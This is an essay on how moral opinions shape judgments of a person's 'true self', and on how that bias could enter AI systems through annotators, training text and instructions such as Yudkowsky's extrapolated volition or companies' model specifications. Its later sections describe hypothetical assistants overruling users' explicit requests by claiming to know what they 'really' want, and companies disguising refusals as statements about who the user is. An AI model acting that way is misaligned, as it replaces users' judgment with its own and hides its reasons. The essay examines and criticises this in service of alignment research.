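Participants in these experiments never had to say that they were overruling anyone. They said that Jim had moved away from himself, or that Sam voted as he did because of how he was raised. Such statements sound like facts about another person, and the people who make them probably believe that they are, but their moral views helped produce them. Someone who believes she is deferring to the real Jim therefore doesn't notice that her own values have influenced the decision, and has no obvious reason to check.

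Cullen argues that the more firmly people believe their political opponents are good deep down, the harder they find it to see that an opponent's choices come from her deepest values. Her projects will seem wrong by her own standards as well as theirs, which he thinks may make coercion seem easier to justify than it should. People usually think that believing in another person's goodness makes someone more tolerant, and research by De Freitas and Cikara supports that. The belief may make people both kinder to their opponents and less willing to take them at their word.

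A proposal about medical decisions carries the same danger. In *The True Self and Decision-Making Capacity*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) respond to the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins, who thinks that doctors need not always follow the decisions of patients with capacity. Her examples are a patient with anorexia who refuses to eat and a patient in passing grief who refuses life-saving treatment. Both can reason well, but their condition leads them to a choice that conflicts with their own longer-term values. Toomey and colleagues connect these cases to the dementia experiments, in which people followed the wishes of patients without capacity if the patients still seemed to be themselves. They suggest that what matters in every case may be whether the decision fits the patient's true self.

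They offer this as a possibility, and they allow that the public may be wrong. The idea is attractive because one rule would cover cases that otherwise need two. But a capacity test, for all its faults, measures something doctors can assess without approving of the patient's choice. A true-self test would let them override a decision the patient understands perfectly, based on a judgment that reflects the doctors' own values to an unknown degree. The true-self test is safest when there is plenty of evidence about what the patient valued before she became ill, as there is in Hawkins's cases, and most dangerous with a stranger, when doctors know little and can fill the gap with their own values.

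Suppose Margo has two daughters. One thinks that a life without memory is a humiliation, and the other thinks that any happy life is worth having. When asked what their mother would say, the first remembers the proud woman who signed the directive, and the second sees the real Margo in the woman who paints and laughs. Both are sincere, and both can point to something Margo said. Nobody has tested whether relatives divide in this way, but one would expect it from how people judged Jim and Sam. Neither Margo's objections nor her directive can settle the matter, because the first daughter attributes the objections to the disease and the second attributes the directive to fears that Margo no longer has.

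## How would the pattern get into a machine told to follow what really speaks for a person?

Margo's daughters would know that they disagreed, but a machine that acts for someone usually gives one answer, and its designers have to tell it beforehand what to do when the person's wishes conflict. Such instructions appear in an early proposal for very powerful AI and in documents that companies now use to shape their models. The experiments described so far tested people, so most of what follows about machines is inference.

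### Fred, Steve and the diamond

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a goal that designers could give an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future. He starts with a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known the facts. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A would not be helping him.

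Whether Fred would switch boxes is a question of fact, and he could confirm the answer by looking inside, so the example doesn't depend on anyone's moral opinions.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to apply similar reasoning to humanity as a whole, acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had "grown up farther together" and "were more the people we wished we were". This last condition changes what Fred wants as well as what he knows, and Yudkowsky explains it with a case of inner conflict. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve, saying that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger over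 the years, even after Fred gave up the mythology behind it, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

This reasoning is close to Frankfurt's, since Fred's own view of his desire determines whether the desire counts. Yudkowsky wants the AI to ask, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" The AI imagines Fred with less hatred because Fred hopes to lose it, regardless of Yudkowsky's own view of murder.

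But the hatred is also bad and the hope is good, so a reader who judges by goodness will reach the same conclusion. The two ways of judging give different answers when the case is reversed. Suppose Fred sincerely believes that honor obliges him to kill Steve, is ashamed of the pity that keeps stopping him, and hopes to become someone who feels none. An AI that followed the same steps would imagine him without the pity, find that this Fred approves of the killing, and count the killing as his volition. Many readers would probably feel that the AI was wrong about what the real Fred wants.

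Yudkowsky could answer that Fred might give up his idea of honor if he knew more. He could also say that the AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, so other people's wishes would block the killing. Both answers are reasonable, but neither settles what Fred himself wants if learning more doesn't change his mind.

Yudkowsky uses "humane" to mean what human beings wish they were. He writes that extrapolating people's volition "seeks out the light in human nature", but adds that he isn't sure about this. The claim is hard to check because people tend to see the true self as good. A designer who compares the extrapolated Fred with his own sense of who Fred really is will tend to be satisfied if Fred turns out to be good.

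Yudkowsky does not expect programmers to get the method exactly right the first time, because the AI is supposed to ask its extrapolated versions of people whether they would want a different method. He also recognizes that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different starting points may lead to different methods, each approved by the people as that method extrapolates them. A method that already treats good desires as the real ones could be one of these, because it would model people as good at heart, and people modeled that way would presumably approve of it.

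### What companies now tell their models

Current models receive more cautious instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses the text in training. When someone asks for help, Claude should consider their immediate desires, the goals behind the request and the standards they haven't mentioned. It should also respect their right to make decisions about their own life and give weight to their long-term wellbeing. Askell and colleagues want this help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

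Anthropic's guidelines for Claude say that acceptable forms of reliance on the model "are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The guidelines also tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, and the company published a new version on October 29, 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says its models need to "understand human intentions and values" to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The company describes the foundation of its approach as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

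In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes, with one cut, a passage on conflicting wishes from the new version of the Model Spec. In it, OpenAI objects to models that follow instructions only literally or aim for immediate approval. It also objects to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be replacing the person's judgment with its own. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

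In these passages, neither company tells its models to act on a judgment about who the user really is, and both evidently saw the danger. But to know which regrets are worth mentioning, or what kind of reliance someone would endorse, a model still has to estimate what that person would think after reflecting. People rarely leave a record of their reflections, so the model has to base much of its estimate on something else. It also has to interpret words like "deep", as in OpenAI's example of a user who realizes that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments". When ordinary people have to say which of someone's commitments is deeper, they tend to choose the one they think is better.

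### Why unwilling addicts can't teach the difference

OpenAI's other example in that passage is a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. As with the unwilling addict and Fred's hatred of Steve, the impulse is worse than the judgment the person reaches on reflection. In a reversed version, a man feels a rush of warmth and writes to forgive his brother, although whenever he thinks it over calmly he concludes that his brother doesn't deserve it. If the aim is to help people do what they would endorse, the model should warn him as readily as it warns the angry user. Many people would probably find that warning intrusive.

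Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The complaint applies to the email, though he does not single it out, because several principles would each lead a model to suggest waiting before sending it.

Designers can end up with such examples without being biased themselves. As Knobe pointed out, the urges that people reject are usually bad, so a designer who wants a clear example of a rejected desire will think of addiction. For the same reason, a large collection of real cases would contain many addicts and few people like Huckleberry Finn.

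A small calculation shows what a machine could learn from such a collection. Suppose annotators read stories and say whether each of a person's motives belongs to the true self. Let E be 1 if the person endorses the motive on reflection and 0 if he rejects it. Let A be 1 if the annotator approves of the motive and 0 if she doesn't. A simple statistical model of her answers is

log-odds of "true self" = a + bE + cA

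The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance that she answers "true self" divided by the chance that she doesn't. It is 0 when the two are equally likely and rises as "true self" becomes more likely. In the formula, a is the log-odds for a motive that neither person approves of, b is the weight of endorsement, and c is the weight of the annotator's approval.

Suppose every story is about an unwilling addict. E and A are both 0 for his craving and both 1 for his wish to quit. Suppose also that annotators place the craving in his true self 12 percent of the time and the wish to quit 88 percent of the time. The log-odds are then about −2 and 2, so a is about −2, and b and c add up to about 4. The data can't determine how that total is divided between b and c, because E and A are always equal, and more stories of this kind wouldn't help.

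The division matters for Jim, the racist in Knobe and Roedder's story who feels drawn to racial equality and wishes he didn't. This table shows the chance that the machine would place each motive in the person's true self:

| Weights | Addict's craving | Addict's wish to quit | Jim's pull toward equality | Jim's belief in racism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 4, c = 0 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| b = 2, c = 2 | 12% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
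| b = 0, c = 4 | 12% | 88% | 88% | 12% |

The three versions give identical answers about addicts. If a designer told them to defer to Jim's true self, the top-row version would help him advance his own race, the bottom-row version would help him act on his sympathy, and the middle version would favor neither.

Something other than the data would have to determine which weights the machine learns. Many training methods penalize large weights, for example by favoring the smallest sum of their squares. That method would produce 2 and 2, because the squares add up to 8 instead of 16. The machine's view of Jim would then depend on a technical setting that nobody chose with people like him in mind.

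A reversed case solves this problem. Suppose annotators place Jim's pull toward equality in his true self 62 percent of the time. The log-odds is then about 0.5, which makes c about 2.5 and b about 1.5. The model then predicts that they will place his belief in racism in his true self 38 percent of the time. If the actual figure is very different, endorsement and approval don't simply add up, and the formula needs another term. That is a real possibility, because deliberateness seemed to matter for bad acts but not for good ones in the praise-and-blame experiment.

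Real training data would be harder to interpret, because developers would have to record whether each annotator approved of each motive. Without that record, the machine has only the stories and the labels. If all the annotators approve of the same things, it can learn to treat their approval as a property of the desires themselves, always labeling the desire for heroin shallow and the desire for sobriety deep. If the annotators disagree, it receives conflicting labels for the same motive and will tend to learn something close to their average.

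### Whose approval the machine learns

This can happen even if developers never ask annotators about true selves. Suppose they show annotators two replies to Pierpont's request to block websites where he could meet other men. In one, the machine installs the block, and in the other, it suggests that he may be fighting who he really is and offers to talk about it first. Annotators choose the reply they think serves him better, and the developers record the choice but not the reason for it. After training on many such choices, the machine has learned what the annotators think of his desires, although nobody mentioned morality.

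Lee and Feldman's participants make a reasonable stand-in for such annotators because they were experienced workers on a website for small paid tasks. The averages from the political part of the replication show how much the choice of annotators could matter. Liberals rated the liberal changes 1.22 points higher than the conservative ones (6.11 against 4.89). Conservatives rated the liberal changes 1.06 points lower (5.57 against 6.63). If a share p of the annotators are liberals and the rest are conservatives, a machine that learns the average rating will put liberal changes ahead by

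1.22p − 1.06(1 − p) = 2.28p − 1.06

| Share of liberals among the annotators | Liberal changes minus conservative changes |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1.06 |
| 25% | −0.49 |
| 46% | about 0 |
| 66% (Lee and Feldman's liberals and conservatives) | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.22 |

If two thirds of the annotators are liberals, the machine learns that someone who used to deny global warming and now supports the environment has come closer to his true self than an atheist who has found religion. If a quarter are liberals, it learns the opposite from the same stories. The order flips when liberals make up about 46 percent of the annotators.

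This calculation leaves out the 160 independents and 11 others in the replication. Including them reduces the gap in the actual sample from 0.43 to 0.37, and adding independents as a fifth of the annotators would barely move the point where the order flips. Chance differences in who took part matter more and, based on the reported effect sizes, could put that point anywhere from about 41 to 52 percent.

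The two sets of stories also differ in how easily the other side can approve of them. Conservatives can readily approve of some liberal changes, such as a greedy person becoming generous, but liberals would not approve so easily of any change in the conservative set. With eight other stories, the order might reverse at a very different point or not at all, so the calculation only illustrates how the makeup of a group of annotators can determine what a machine learns.

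Near the flip, the machine's average ratings for the two kinds of change would be about equal, as the independents' were, so it would look fair and pass a test for political balance. But the ratings would be equal because the two groups' moral opinions canceled out, and the machine would have learned nothing about the people in the stories.

Balancing the annotators might not have this effect on a modern language model, which can use clues about the person it is talking to to predict how someone like that would answer. Such a model might tell Pierpont the preacher that his faith was the real him, and tell a gay friend who was worried about Pierpont that Pierpont's desire was. Each would hear what he already believed, so neither would have a reason to question it.

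Software that predicts what a patient would choose if she could still decide for herself could have a related problem if a hospital trained it on decisions people made for others. In the experiment by Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, people who would refuse treatment were more willing to hold their own future selves to that refusal than to hold a stranger to it. Software trained on decisions about strangers would therefore set aside some refusals that the people who made those decisions would want respected in their own case.

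### What a model picks up from text

A language model learns much from human writing before any annotator rates its answers. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default" for this reason. The true self is presumably one of these concepts. Stories of recovery from addiction often describe a person getting herself back, and readers of Dickens learn that Scrooge had a generous nature all along. Knobe notes that when people think about what the United States is "really all about", they tend to think of the good things about it.

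A model that learned the words "really" and "deep down" from such sentences would tend to apply them to what is morally good. A developer who then told it to serve what users really want, or their deeper commitments, would unintentionally introduce that bias. Changing the annotators might correct it in the cases they rated, but the model would still use the words in their ordinary sense everywhere else.

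Human writing also contains stories in which the hidden self is bad. Tartuffe is a fraud underneath, and detective novels often end by revealing that the kindest person in the house is the murderer. Human writing also includes Frankfurt's theory, the objections to it, and the psychological research on the good-true-self pattern. A model trained on all of this might reproduce the pattern, or it might recognize the question and answer as a philosopher would. We can't tell which from the training text alone.

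One search found no studies of how language models judge people's true selves. The closest work is on other questions. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, which could be a reason to expect flattering answers about true selves. But a model that overstates virtue everywhere would be just as flattering about people's surface selves, whereas the good-true-self pattern is a difference between the two.

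*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) reports which descriptions of itself a model says it would prefer, and cautions against treating the ranking as evidence of morally relevant desire. Results of this kind don't show how a model would judge anyone else, because it could rank honesty and kindness highest for itself and still accept what a preacher says about his own desires.

### A moral verdict that looks like a fact

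Suppose the machine in Pierpont's preaching years learned from people who see nothing wrong with his desires, and it tells him he doesn't really want the block. If its developers had openly written a rule against helping people suppress their homosexuality, he could have argued that his faith was his own business, or chosen another product. Instead, the machine makes a claim about his mind. All he can do is deny it, and the machine's theory predicts that a man whose church has hidden his true self from him would do so.

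With different annotators, a gay man who is at peace with himself and wants help finding a partner would have the same trouble. The machine might treat his request as superficial and respond instead to a supposed deeper wish to stop. He couldn't dispute the religious doctrine behind this response because the machine would never mention it.

The machine's developers would have trouble noticing the problem. They usually check whether a machine judges people correctly by comparing its answers with those of human raters. If the raters have the same moral views as the annotators, the machine will agree with them and seem perceptive.

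Yudkowsky writes that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," that settles the matter. Yudkowsky would not trust a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

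Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to the AI. In the case of Steve, the AI may go further and act on a conclusion that Fred would accept only after a long education. The exemption makes some sense for the machine he imagines, which knows Fred's mind in detail and can predict how Fred would change. It makes much less sense for a machine that has only Fred's words and actions to go on. That machine learned what a real self is from the ratings and writing of people, whose judgment Yudkowsky considers too unreliable for the job.

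Some users would gladly accept the verdict, because people rate their own true selves as very good and like to hear that their failings are superficial. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, reports that the potential for AI to weaken people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions appears to be increasing. A claim about a user's true self could weaken his judgment about his values. He might give up a conviction because he thought he had discovered something about himself, when he had only learned what the annotators approved of.

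A machine doesn't need a theory of the racist Jim's true self to refuse to help him advance his race. A defender of the pattern could say that siding with people's better impulses makes machines safer, since a machine that took Jim at his word would help him. But Askell and colleagues distinguish the people Claude acts for from others whose interests it should also consider, and discrimination harms those others. A machine could refuse for that reason and say so, which would leave Jim free to argue about whether discrimination is wrong. Pierpont's request to block websites and Margo's treatment mainly concern their own lives. A machine that overruled either of them couldn't point to harm to others, so it would be relying almost entirely on its view of who that person really is.

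## What could such a machine be told instead?

Because moral opinions shape judgments of the true self, a designer could drop the phrase "true self" and give the machine a more definite instruction. Four instructions seem worth comparing. The machine could follow whatever the person endorses on reflection. It could side with her better impulse and say openly that it is making a moral judgment. It could describe the conflict to her and ask what she wants. Or it could defer to her within moral limits that its designers have published.

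Four familiar cases show how these instructions differ. One Sandra craves heroin and wants to lose the craving. The other Sandra is repelled by heroin and wants to lose her aversion so that she can fit in with her friends. Jim feels drawn toward racial equality and wishes he didn't. The student loves major A but always concludes that she should study B. Suppose each asks the machine for help acting on their considered view and weakening the feeling that gets in the way.

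| Instruction | Sandra, who craves heroin | Sandra, who is repelled by heroin | Jim | The student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow what the person endorses | Helps her quit | Helps her start using | Helps him suppress his sympathy | Helps her stick to B |
| Side with the better impulse | Helps her quit | Sides with her aversion | Sides with his sympathy | Has no answer, since neither major is morally better |
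| Describe the conflict and ask | Helps her quit if she confirms | Helps her start if she confirms | Helps him if he confirms | Helps with whichever she picks |
| Defer within stated limits | Helps her quit | Refuses, if the limits cover grave danger to the user | Refuses, because discrimination harms others | Helps her stick to B |

These verdicts are based on the wording of the instructions, not on tests of any machine. The addict gets much the same help in every row, so her case can't help a designer choose between the instructions.

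### Following the considered view

The first instruction keeps other people's values out of the machine's decisions. A liberal designer's machine and a conservative designer's machine would treat Pierpont alike, because each would act only on what he approved of. He could have his websites blocked while he was a preacher and unblocked after he changed his mind. But the machine would also help Jim become a more consistent racist and help the second Sandra take up heroin.

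A defender could say that Jim would reject his racism if he reflected for longer. But the machine would then be acting on a prediction, and that prediction could again reflect the annotators' morality.

There is also the question of when the person's approval counts. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. They propose that a machine should try to improve a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One of them concerns reflective endorsement:

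D(τ; θ) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, θ is the person's preferences at the end of it, D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

Jim can satisfy this constraint in two opposite ways. The machine could help him smother his sympathy until none is left, or encourage it until he gives up his racism, and in either case the man he becomes would approve of what happened.

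Kanwal and Tran's constraint on conflict between layers has the same problem. One measure they suggest is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how likely each layer is to choose each action. Measured in bits, it is 0 when two layers agree completely and 1 when they are completely opposed. If Jim's feelings would choose the fair action 90 percent of the time and his convictions 10 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.53. It falls to 0 whether his convictions rise to 90 percent or his feelings fall to 10 percent.

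They also want to limit manipulation, which would probably stop a machine from secretly cultivating Jim's sympathy but not from giving him help he asked for. Their idea of well-being includes objective aspects of a good life, so it could count against his request. But then the decision would depend on someone's judgment about what is good for Jim.

### Siding with the better impulse

A designer could accept that ordinary judgments of the true self are partly moral and adopt them for that reason. A good friend of Huckleberry Finn would not help him suppress his sympathy for Jim, however sincerely he asked. A helper who always serves a person's considered view will serve cruel principles too, and an unwelcome feeling of sympathy may be all that protects other people from them.

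The person might even have agreed to this in advance. Most people think their own true selves are good, and if asked, many would probably tell a machine to side with their feelings if their principles ever became the crueler of the two. Also, if the machine says it thinks sympathy is better than racism, Jim can argue with it.

One objection is that people disagree about which impulse is better. In the story of Mark, the preacher or humanist in conflict with himself, liberals and conservatives would give the machine opposite instructions. A defender could sensibly restrict the rule to matters on which nearly everyone agrees, such as racism and heroin, but that would reduce it to a short list of things the machine won't help with.

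The other objection is that the machine would be overruling the person. If equality is better than racism, the machine has a good reason to refuse Jim's request, but it doesn't follow that it may try to change his feelings without his consent. A helper who thinks someone is already partly on the right side may be especially tempted to do this.

An experiment in *The Head, Heart, and Soul* gives some evidence of the temptation. About 1,000 adults read part of an interview about abortion. When the speaker's gut favored one side and his careful thoughts the other, participants considered him easier to persuade than a speaker with a settled view (5.13 against 4.09 out of 7). They were more likely to offer to write him a note arguing for their own position (19 percent against 11 percent). Part of this difference is trivial, since some of the settled speakers already agreed with the participant.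 When the speaker was torn but didn't say which side his gut favored, 14 percent offered to write, which is not reliably different from 19 percent.

The rule also doesn't cover the student's case. Knobe expects most people to see her love of A as the real her, but if the machine acted on that, it would set aside her plans because of a popular theory about feelings, without any moral reason.

### Asking

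*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that software that chooses which videos and articles people see could hardly support their authenticity without asking them what they want it to recommend. The software relies mainly on behavior, which can't reveal people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone who keeps clicking on gossip about faded celebrities may wish that she didn't. The article concludes that the software should also tell users why they see what they see.

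There is some evidence that the answers are worth having. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* found that participants were often very accurate about how they had made a choice, and more accurate than informed observers. The choices were between options with several features, so the result may not extend to someone as divided as Pierpont.

There is also a theoretical case for not acting at once. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a person in a conflict does better to refine her values before acting than to act on the ones she has. It compares this to the known result that learning about the world never lowers the expected value of a decision. That result assumes that learning has no drawbacks, but questions take time and can be annoying.

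A simple calculation shows when a question is worth the trouble. Let q be the probability, in the machine's estimate, that it has guessed correctly what the person wants. Let L be the cost to her of a wrong guess and k the cost of a question. If her answer would settle the matter, the machine should ask when

(1 − q)L > k

Suppose k is 1 and L is 50, so the machine should ask whenever q is below 0.98. If it is 60 percent sure what Pierpont wants, its expected loss from guessing is 20, so it asks. If its training has made it 99 percent sure that his desire reflects his true self, the expected loss is only 0.5, so it doesn't ask. The annotators' moral opinions can therefore determine whether the machine asks him. Designers could prevent this by requiring the machine to ask whenever it is about to act against an explicit request, however confident it is.

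They could ask fewer questions by letting people answer in advance. On a calm day, Sandra could tell the machine what to do if she asks for her dealer's number at two in the morning. But choosing a calm day favors her considered view. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger and arousal change what people want, and that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options, so any way of asking is likely to favor one side a little.

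*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method that deliberately encourages reflection. A language model talks with a user to help her think through her values and turn them into guidance for an AI system. Such a conversation might lead Jim to doubt his racism, or it might help him express it more precisely. If he has already thought the matter through, asking him will usually lead to the same result as following what he endorses.

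The wording of the question matters too. In two further experiments, with 177 and 526 participants, Oktar and Lombrozo varied how important authenticity was to a decision. This changed how much people thought one should rely on intuition and how willing they were to endorse advice from experts or algorithms. A machine that asks the student which major is "really her" could therefore push her toward A, so it would do better to ask which one she wants help with.

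The machine also has to decide how to describe the conflict. In the abortion experiment, supporters of abortion rights were more inclined than opponents to think that the speaker truly supported those rights, by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The gap disappeared when the speaker didn't say which side his gut was on. The researchers think people use the contrast between gut and head to justify the answer they already favor. But in a similar experiment with 608 people before the 2020 presidential election, Trump and Biden supporters each tended to think that an undecided voter truly preferred their own candidate, whether or not the story mentioned gut and head. Leaving those words out seems sensible but may not help much.

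### Does asking escape the pattern?

People also see the good in themselves as more authentic. Jongman-Sereno and Leary (2016), in *Self-perceived Authenticity is Contaminated by the Valence of One's Behavior*, asked people to imagine doing good and bad things that they authentically did or did not want to do. How authentic they judged their behavior to be depended partly on whether it was good, even after the researchers accounted for what they had wanted. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) cite several other studies in which good behavior or a good mood affected how authentic people said they felt.

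The tendency may be stronger when people judge themselves. In the main experiment on gut and head, participants on average rated another person's true preference at 3.94 out of 7 for neutral actions and 2.95 for bad ones. They rated their own at 4.03 and 2.31.

The bias does less harm in people's judgments of themselves than in their judgments of others. If Pierpont says that his faith is the real him because he thinks his faith is good, the values behind the answer are at least his own. If the question is about how to live, he has answered it properly. The bias becomes dangerous when the machine needs accurate information about the person. If Sandra believes that her craving isn't really her, she may underestimate it and refuse a safeguard that she will need. The machine should take her word about what she wants but make its own forecast of what she will do.

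People may also give the answer that sounds best. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people's accounts of when they wanted help with emails didn't match their choices. It suggests that people emphasize urgency partly because it sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Pierpont would have had much stronger reasons to tell a machine what his church wanted to hear.

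### Limits that are stated as limits

Under the fourth instruction, the machine normally does what the person has decided but refuses requests that cross a published limit. It tells Jim that it won't help because discrimination harms other people, though it can accept that his racism is sincere. Anyone can read the limit and criticize it.

The second Sandra's case is harder because the main danger is to her. If the limits covered only harm to others, the machine would have to help her start using heroin. Most designers would probably add a limit for grave physical danger to the user. This limit is openly paternalistic, but the machine's refusal would leave her free to think what she likes about her aversion. If the machine told her that the real Sandra doesn't want heroin, it would have a reason to keep interfering after she objected.

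A limit on harm to oneself must also be narrow. A conservative designer might believe that Pierpont harms himself by giving in to his desire, and a liberal designer might believe that he does so by suppressing it. If the limit covered harm of that kind, either designer could use it to overrule him for his own good. It should cover only dangers that both would recognize, such as an overdose. Publishing the limits doesn't make them neutral, but it lets people see whose values they reflect.

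Limits also don't determine which decision the machine should follow when a person has made two that conflict. Sandra can settle this in advance for her bad nights, but it is too late to ask Margo. For patients like Margo, someone has to choose between the old instruction and the present wish, and a rule to defer to the person only obscures that choice.

Designers may also be tempted to disguise the limits. A company that wants to keep its users might prefer "this isn't who you are" to "we don't allow this" because it sounds kinder. The instruction would therefore have to cover both when the machine refuses and how it explains the refusal.

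This instruction seems the best of the four, provided that the machine also asks when it is unsure. The machine will sometimes help people do things they would be better off not doing. The student, for example, may spend three years on B and regret it. That still seems better than having a machine decide which of her wishes is the real one.

### Teaching a machine the difference

Under any of these instructions, a machine still has to distinguish what a person endorses from what is good, so the examples it learns from must include cases where the two differ.

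Some current tests don't do this. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, whose scenarios set a user's immediate preference against a long-term goal. One sets preventing injuries against the intensity of a workout. The instructions for generating the scenarios treat the goal as what the user genuinely wants and give the AI the same goal. This makes sense for studying advice on how to reach a goal, but a machine could do well by always siding with the long-term goal. The test lacks the reversed case, which might be a man who wants to rise in his firm but keeps losing time because he can't help visiting a sick friend.

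Neutral cases are easier to find. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) describes a dataset of opposed preferences, such as taking or avoiding risks, seeking immediate or delayed gratification, and deciding intuitively or more deliberately. The last pair is close to the student's conflict. A full set would have six kinds of story, in which a person either rejects or welcomes a good, bad or neutral impulse.

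The choice of annotators matters as much as the choice of stories. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) separates moral questions from questions of prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence, and from purely descriptive ones. It kept a pair of options only if at least four of five annotators agreed on which was better and on what kind of question it was. This filter produced clean examples, but it would work poorly for judgments of the true self. Suppose that liberals and conservatives always vote with their own side on stories like Mark's. With a panel of three liberals and two conservatives, the filter would discard all of these stories. With four liberals and one conservative, it would keep them all and treat the liberals' answers as correct. Developers should instead recruit annotators with opposed values, record what each of them thinks of the impulse,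 and keep the disagreements.

They can't rely on annotators to explain their answers. In another experiment in *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, 406 people predicted whether a man called Chris, whose gut feelings and careful thoughts disagreed, would get a COVID-19 vaccine. People who were vaccinated or planned to get vaccinated thought it more likely than those who refused (4.51 against 3.43 out of 7). When they explained their predictions, 55 percent mentioned gut feelings or careful thought, and only 12 percent appealed to norms, for example by saying that most people are vaccinated.

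It would be better to ask three separate questions about each story: does the character endorse the impulse, is it good, and is it really her? Newman and colleagues did part of this in their experiment on happiness, where participants also rated whether Maria was living the kind of life she should be living. Giving each question to different annotators would keep one answer from influencing the next.

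The stories also need neutral wording. In *NoRA* (2026), a test of how models reason about what to do in everyday scenes, annotators first list five to ten facts about a scene, avoiding words like "rude" when they can describe what is visible instead. Under a similar rule, annotators could write that Jim sometimes acts on his sympathy and wishes he wouldn't, but not that he is decent underneath.

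A machine may still mix up its answers to separate questions. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked language models to rate sentences whose grammar and moral content varied independently. Human ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05), but those of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, were clearly correlated (r = 0.46). On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77, and that of a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. The proprietary models did not show this effect for grammar, but some did for economic value. The economic result is less clear, because a model might take the question to be about the whole event and not just the object mentioned.

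The two stories about Jim would make a good test of the same kind. He rejects his impulse in both, so a machine should give the same answer about what he endorses whether the impulse is good or bad. Human participants rated his beliefs nearly the same in both stories. If a machine fails, its developers might try reversing the part of its internal activity that tracks morality, which fixed the confusion in tests by Cho and colleagues. But a machine needs its moral knowledge to apply limits, so the developers would have to confine the change to questions about what the person endorses.

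None of this work asks a machine all three questions about the same person. Kanwal and Tran come closest in theory, because they treat well-being, inner conflict and endorsement as separate quantities, but they offer a mathematical sketch without data. No one has tested whether training a machine on reversed cases like Jim's would help it handle a different kind of conflict, such as Pierpont's, or whether users would rather hear an open refusal than a flattering claim about who they really are.
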